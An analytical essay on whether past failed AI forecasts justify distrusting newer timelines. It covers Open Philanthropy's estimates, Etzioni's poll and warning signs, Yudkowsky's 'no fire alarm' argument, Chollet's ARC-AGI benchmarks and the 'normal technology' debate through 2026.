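Brooks graded his forecasts one by one, but many people who doubted that human-level AI was near argued more generally that AI researchers had promised too much before, and that current forecasts deserved less trust because they resembled the old ones. One reader made the same point in a MetaFilter discussion of *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), writing that AI had been "ten years away for much longer than I have been alive".

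The argument from past failed forecasts supports a modest discount on new ones, but people have used it to justify a large one. Open Philanthropy is the clearest example of someone studying the old forecasts before deciding how much to discount, and it concluded that they should change its own estimate very little.

### How much past failures prove

Early AI researchers were too optimistic, but mainly before 1973, and they had a lot in common. Muehlhauser reports that some of the earliest believed a program able to play brilliant chess would have captured the core of human thought. When that belief proved wrong, every forecast that depended on it failed too, so those failures are not separate pieces of evidence.

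Many researchers learned from these failures. In 1977 John McCarthy, one of the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop, said that further progress needed conceptual breakthroughs and might take "five to 500 years". In 1982 Patrick Winston of MIT complained to Fortune, "We're being whipsawed by our history," and worried that a new fad would end in disappointment. People who discount forecasts by researchers like McCarthy, who had already allowed for the field's old mistakes, may be correcting for the same error twice.

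Like the founders, forecasters in the 2010s liked their field, and many of them gained from enthusiasm about it. But their evidence was different, because deep learning kept improving as data and computing power grew. The comparison also depends on which old forecasts one picks. The promises of the 1960s suggest that a new forecast is probably too early, while the forecasts for the Putnam competition and the MATH benchmark suggest that it is probably too late.

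A simple calculation shows how much a missed date should change the estimated chance of later ones. Suppose we know only how many years researchers have tried and failed to build human-level AI. A standard rule sets the chance of success in the first year at 1/k and lowers it after each failure, so that after n years the chance for the next year is 1/(n + k). The chance of success within the next m years is then m/(n + k + m − 1). The table applies this to a twenty-year period, counting from 1956.

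| Chance given for the first year | Chance within 20 years, seen from 1956 | Chance within 20 years, seen from 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 25% |
| 1 in 300 | 6% | 5% |

Sixty years of failure count heavily against anyone as confident as the founders were, but only lightly against someone who claimed in 2016 that there was a 10 percent chance of success within twenty years. Neither of the 2016 figures is a good forecast, because the rule is based only on time and leaves out other factors, such as the huge growth in researchers and computing power.

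### What Open Philanthropy concluded

Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, made almost exactly that claim. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he estimated at least a 10 percent chance that "transformative AI" would arrive within twenty years. He meant AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, which it might do without matching every human ability.

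People had told Karnofsky to discount researchers' views heavily because of past "false alarms". Using Muehlhauser's study, he accepted that researchers had been badly wrong in at least one period, and that Open Philanthropy might well have believed them. But he saw little sign of the same mistake after the mid-1970s. He thought it was reasonable to discount researchers' views somewhat because people tend to be too enthusiastic about their own field, but that the history gave little further reason to do so.

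The study's influence is documented, because Muehlhauser did it to inform Open Philanthropy's view of timelines and Karnofsky cites it as the basis for his answer. Karnofsky later used it to answer the same worry on his blog, Cold Takes. But the study only removed an objection. The case for 10 percent came mostly from long conversations with three young researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They were Karnofsky's friends and, as he admitted, not a representative sample. They and three others listed the main unsolved problems in AI and found none that clearly required decades of trial and error.

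Karnofsky thought deep learning might need only one to three more breakthroughs of similar importance to produce transformative AI. That was a good judgement about how far the method could go, though nobody can check his 10 percent estimate until 2036. The estimate still mattered immediately, because he wrote that AI would have been a lower funding priority for the organisation without it.

### Etzioni's poll and his warning signs

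Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, tried to show that experts were not worried. In March 2016 he asked 193 fellows of the main American AI association when "superintelligence", an intellect far better than people at nearly everything, would arrive. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports the 80 replies. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5 percent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent more than 25 years, and 25 percent "never". Etzioni called anything more than 25 years away "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity.

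Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, replied that Etzioni had not asked about threats. Müller and Bostrom had asked about them, and more than half of the most-cited researchers who responded gave at least a 15 percent chance that AI's effect on humanity would be bad or catastrophic. Russell himself had ticked "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll and was very worried. Dafoe and Russell wrote that, by Etzioni's logic, people should also ignore the dangers of climate change.

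They were right about this, but they overreached in suggesting that the poll could equally have been headlined "75 percent of experts think superintelligence is inevitable." Someone who ticks "more than 25 years" may think superintelligence is only likely, not inevitable. Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, but did not withdraw his conclusion.

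Neither side used the record of past forecasts as evidence about dates. The only part of the poll that can be checked so far was correct, since superintelligence did not arrive within ten years. The most popular answer is almost useless as a forecast because it would be correct whether superintelligence arrived in 2042 or 2500.

In 2020 Etzioni made a more useful proposal, naming four "canaries", or warning signs that human-level AI was getting closer. This time he did use the 2010s as evidence, pointing out that driverless cars were further away than Elon Musk had expected. *Response to Oren Etzioni’s “How to know if artificial intelligence...”* (2020) reprints the article with a critic's objections.

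| Canary | Late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI formulates its own learning problems | Partly; AI can design and run experiments, but people usually choose the problem |
| Cars drive as well as people | Partly; driverless taxis work in some cities, with remote helpers |
| AI does a doctor's whole job | No, though many doctors and patients ask chatbots for advice |
| AI holds a substantive conversation on a rich topic | Yes |

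To show how far off the last one was, Etzioni gave Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, a version of the Winograd sentence about the trophy and asked what to do. Alexa answered, "I don't know that one." But Etzioni had tested a consumer product, and the best language models in laboratories had mastered such sentences a few months earlier. ChatGPT was released less than three years after his test.

The critic's best objection was that waiting for a canary to collapse could leave too little time to prepare, if preparing takes many years. Etzioni expected "ample time" after a collapse, but had chosen the canaries as signs that breakthroughs were near.

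### No fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, had already argued that no sign would settle the matter. His essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) takes its title from a 1968 experiment in which smoke filled a room where students were answering a questionnaire. Students reacted 75 percent of the time when alone, but only 10 percent of the time when they sat with two actors who ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm works mainly by making it socially safe to leave, and predicted that nothing short of human-level AI would make it equally safe to act on the danger of AI.

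Yudkowsky also answered the argument from past failure with examples of experts who had been too pessimistic. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 percent sure that a nuclear chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he ran one. Yudkowsky argued that experts make this mistake because "I don't see how to do it" feels the same whether the breakthrough is two years away or fifty.

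Michael Aird, who agreed with much of the essay, checked these stories in *Failures in technology forecasting?* (2020). Aird found that the evidence for Wright's remark is a speech Wright gave in 1908, when the story made the achievement sound more impressive. Fermi had put the chance at 10 percent, which may have been reasonable even though the reaction worked. Aird's more important objection was that people looking for bad forecasts by experts could find a few whether experts were usually right or usually wrong. The same objection applies to the famous quotations from early AI researchers, so neither set of examples shows how often experts are too early or too late.

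Yudkowsky's best evidence came from a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom agreed that human-level AI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One said a robot could not put away the dishes without breaking them, and the other said AI would not score 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to.

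Both seem to have been right, though the second only narrowly. According to the essay, the deadline was about a year after October 2017, and programs did not pass 80 percent until 2019. The panellists knew their field well enough to make sound two-year forecasts, but this gives little support to what they said about the next several decades.

### The dispute over Open Philanthropy's timelines

In December 2025, Yudkowsky accused Open Philanthropy of expecting AI too late in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2025). He wrote that as late as 2020, Open Philanthropy's thinking centred on a report by its researcher Ajeya Cotra, which put the median date for transformative AI about 30 years away. He believed these views had controlled its grants, and asked insiders for evidence that people with shorter timelines had directed substantial sums before ChatGPT.

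Cotra had estimated how much computation it would take to train such an AI, partly by comparison with the human brain and evolution, and then when that much would be affordable. Yudkowsky had attacked this approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), which opens with an invented argument with Hans Moravec, a roboticist who in 1988 had used trends in computing power to project human-level AI for about 2010. This is a better use of a failed forecast than discounting all new forecasts, because it identifies the method that the old and new ones share. Unlike most people who cite past failures, Yudkowsky concluded that Cotra's date was too late.

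The replies to his 2025 post mostly defended the organisation's decisions. One commenter who had known the organisation well accepted "about 30 years" as a rough summary of its view in 2020, but said this had made little difference to grants for technical research, because people prefer to prepare for the cases in which AI comes soon. Another cited a 2016 post in which Karnofsky stated plainly that the chance of AI within twenty years was an important reason for spending money on it. That post is the strongest evidence in the thread because it was written nine years before the dispute. Much of the rest is recollection, some of it from people defending their own work.

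A commenter who had overseen Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022, evidently Karnofsky, quoted his 2021 estimates of at least a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a 50 percent chance by 2060. He now thought it more likely than not by about 2031, and accepted that his earlier dates might count as bad timelines. But he argued that a poor forecast can still lead to good decisions, because even a 10 percent chance by 2036 had been enough to justify urgent work.

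These replies weaken the charge about money more than the charge about dates. But Cotra's date can't yet count as wrong, because transformative AI had not arrived by the end of 2026. One commenter made this point by comparing Cotra's forecast with Yudkowsky's own record. In 2017 Yudkowsky had bet at even odds, apparently half in jest, that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030. The commenter reckoned that if AI capable of this came after 2037, Cotra's forecast would have been closer. Yudkowsky answered that saying "I don't know" is better than giving a wrong date, which may be true, though such an answer can't be scored for accuracy.

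Yudkowsky also wrote in the thread that ChatGPT seemed to be "the only thing that broke the logjam" in getting people to take AI seriously. This counts against part of his 2017 essay, which said that no event would make it respectable to worry about AI, because ChatGPT largely did. He was right that such an event would not bring agreement about dates.

### A journalist's second thoughts

Dylan Matthews was among those who had not taken the subject seriously. In 2015 he attended a conference of effective altruists, people who try to do the most good they can with their money and careers. He had expected talk of malaria nets and farm animals, and was dismayed that most conversations were about AI. He warned in Vox that speculation about a technology that did not exist was distracting the movement. In *The AI people have been right a lot* (Matthews, 2026) he says it is "extremely, extremely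 obvious that I was wrong".

Matthews gives two reasons for the mistake. He assumed that if AI were so important, computer scientists, banks and insurers would be preparing for it, and he distrusted arguments that relied on imagining the future. He could take self-driving cars seriously because companies were already testing them, but not an AI that could outsmart people. He does not mention old failed forecasts as a reason, so his case is an example of how people dismissed AI, but not evidence that the record of hype influenced them.

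Matthews now gives more weight to surprising predictions from the people he met there. Some of his evidence is good. He points out that Cotra and another forecaster, Peter Wildeford, predicted most of AI's progress in 2025 accurately, though they expected AI companies to earn much less than they did. But the people he names from 2015 became famous partly because they were right, and he now works for Open Philanthropy, which has since been renamed. Those people were also right about AI's importance, which doesn't show that they are right about when it will match people. Matthews seems aware of this distinction, since he still doubts the most extreme predictions and promises only to listen to them.

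### Chollet's puzzles

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, expressed doubts about deep learning in a form that anyone could check. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that high scores on particular tasks are weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can achieve them with enough training data. He cited successes of the 2010s as evidence, including an OpenAI program that had beaten the world champions at the video game Dota 2 after practising for the equivalent of 45,000 years. When the public could play against it, people found ways to beat it within days. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns something new.

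His test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids in which the same rule, such as filling in every closed shape, turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, and each has a different rule, so memorising old answers should not help much. Chollet wrote that no existing machine-learning technique, including deep learning, seemed able to tackle them.

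| Version | Released | Early AI score | Later AI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | About 20%, the winner of a 2020 contest | 87.5%, OpenAI's o3, December 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 3%, o3, May 2025 | 95.8%, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Under 1%, the best models at launch | 79%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 |

The first version of the test went unbeaten for five years, which supports Chollet's claim that the systems of 2019 lacked something. The o3 result then showed that a language model could acquire much of what was missing after training to reason at length before answering. Its score of 87.5 percent overstated its ability a little, since o3 had trained on many of the public practice puzzles and used an enormous amount of computation. With a tighter limit on spending, it scored 75.7 percent.

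Chollet called this a real advance but not human-level AI, and his organisation, ARC Prize, released harder versions. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, 2025) kept the grids but combined several rules in one puzzle. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) replaced the grid puzzles with small games that come without instructions, so the player must also discover the goal. People could solve all of the games.

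Chollet described the first test as unfinished in 2019, which weakens any charge that he moved the goalposts with later versions. He has also said he would change his mind once nobody can invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. By that standard the gap is closing quickly. AI took five years to do well on the first version, at most 20 months on the second and about eight months on the third, although companies now work on these tests deliberately.

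The latest scores also depend on the test setup. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes ARC Prize's report that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the third version with the standard setup and 100 percent with one adapted to OpenAI's models. Either score would have been very hard to believe in March.

### Newton against Marcus

In *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* (December 2024), the technology journalist Casey Newton divided commentators into those who think AI is "fake and sucks" and those who think it is "real and dangerous", and sided with the second group. His main evidence was current use. In a passage that Birchtree's *AI, self-driving, and evolving your opinions on new tech over time* quotes, he wrote that the most persuasive way to show that AI is real is to describe what people already do with it.

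Newton's article discusses past hype mainly when describing what sceptics supposedly believe. He associated Gary Marcus with the view that language models are one more "Silicon Valley folly" and will soon fade like NFTs, the digital collectibles whose prices had collapsed. Marcus denied holding this view. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism* (2024), he says human-level AI will come, though not soon, and language models will survive as one tool among many. He adds that an unreliable AI can be dangerous precisely because people use it anyway, for example to aim weapons. Dave Karpf, in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, also accepts that AI is real but calls the hype "manufactured".

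Newton's two groups therefore described his main target poorly. Newton's argument from current use was sound, but it doesn't show when AI will match people. Marcus also wrote that he would "bet a lot" on language models giving diminishing returns "now or very soon". That bet has gone badly in the two years since, although he wanted governments to prepare in case he was wrong.

### AI as a normal technology

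Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the most serious use of the 2010s as evidence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations are slow to adopt new methods. They had examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. One newer tool, meant to warn hospitals of sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection), missed two thirds of cases.

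They also compare driverless cars with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself to play Go at a world-class level within hours. Both improved through practice, but the cars took more than two decades because companies had to make each stage of practice on real roads safe before expanding it. Brooks had made a similar argument about slow deployment in 2017, though the similarity does not show that he influenced them.

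The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) calls this evidence "a relic of the 2010s AI debate". A hospital had to buy and install a sepsis tool and train staff to use it, but a doctor can open a chatbot without asking anyone. The reply cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. It argues that the boldest users will set the pace, above all AI companies, which can use AI to build better AI.

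Both sides have a point, because they describe different kinds of adoption. The doctors' figure shows that a general tool can spread very fast when individuals choose it, but not that hospitals will let AI make the decisions, which is closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor doubt. The driverless taxis of 2026 fit their account well, but their examples are less relevant to work inside a software company, where mistakes are rarely fatal. *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes a related objection, that effects that start gradually need not stay gradual.

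Kapoor and Narayanan also examine new claims individually, which is more informative than pointing out that companies have exaggerated before. When Google announced in 2026 that AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues questioned whether this meant AI could now build complex software cheaply.

The AI Futures Project has made dated forecasts of its own. In 2025 it expected AI to start improving itself rapidly within two to ten years, and its best-known scenario is titled *AI 2027*. Yudkowsky complained in the Open Philanthropy thread that choosing that title sacrificed credibility "come 2027". Members of the project answered that 2027 was a plausible date and never a confident prediction. Both may be right, since people looking for a failed AI forecast are unlikely to read the qualifications.

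### Forecasts in 2026

Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a median date of 2050 for AI that outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical job. The panel's superforecasters, who have excellent records on shorter-term questions, gave a median of 2047. Both figures assume that it happens this century. They come without reasons, so we can't tell from them how much weight the panel gave to earlier failed forecasts. The closeness of the two medians isn't strong evidence that they are right, because both groups could be making the same mistake.

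The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave reasons when he changed his mind about timelines in November 2026. Earlier that year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics. This documents the influence of a success in 2026, not of the failures of the 2010s.

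Whether Patel is right depends on how closely other work resembles mathematics. A computer can check a proof within hours, but an AI researcher may need weeks and a lot of expensive hardware to test an idea, and a doctor may need years. Two weeks later, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave AI only about a 20 percent chance of rapidly improving itself beyond any human expert before 2029, and his median date for the automation of all work was 2040.
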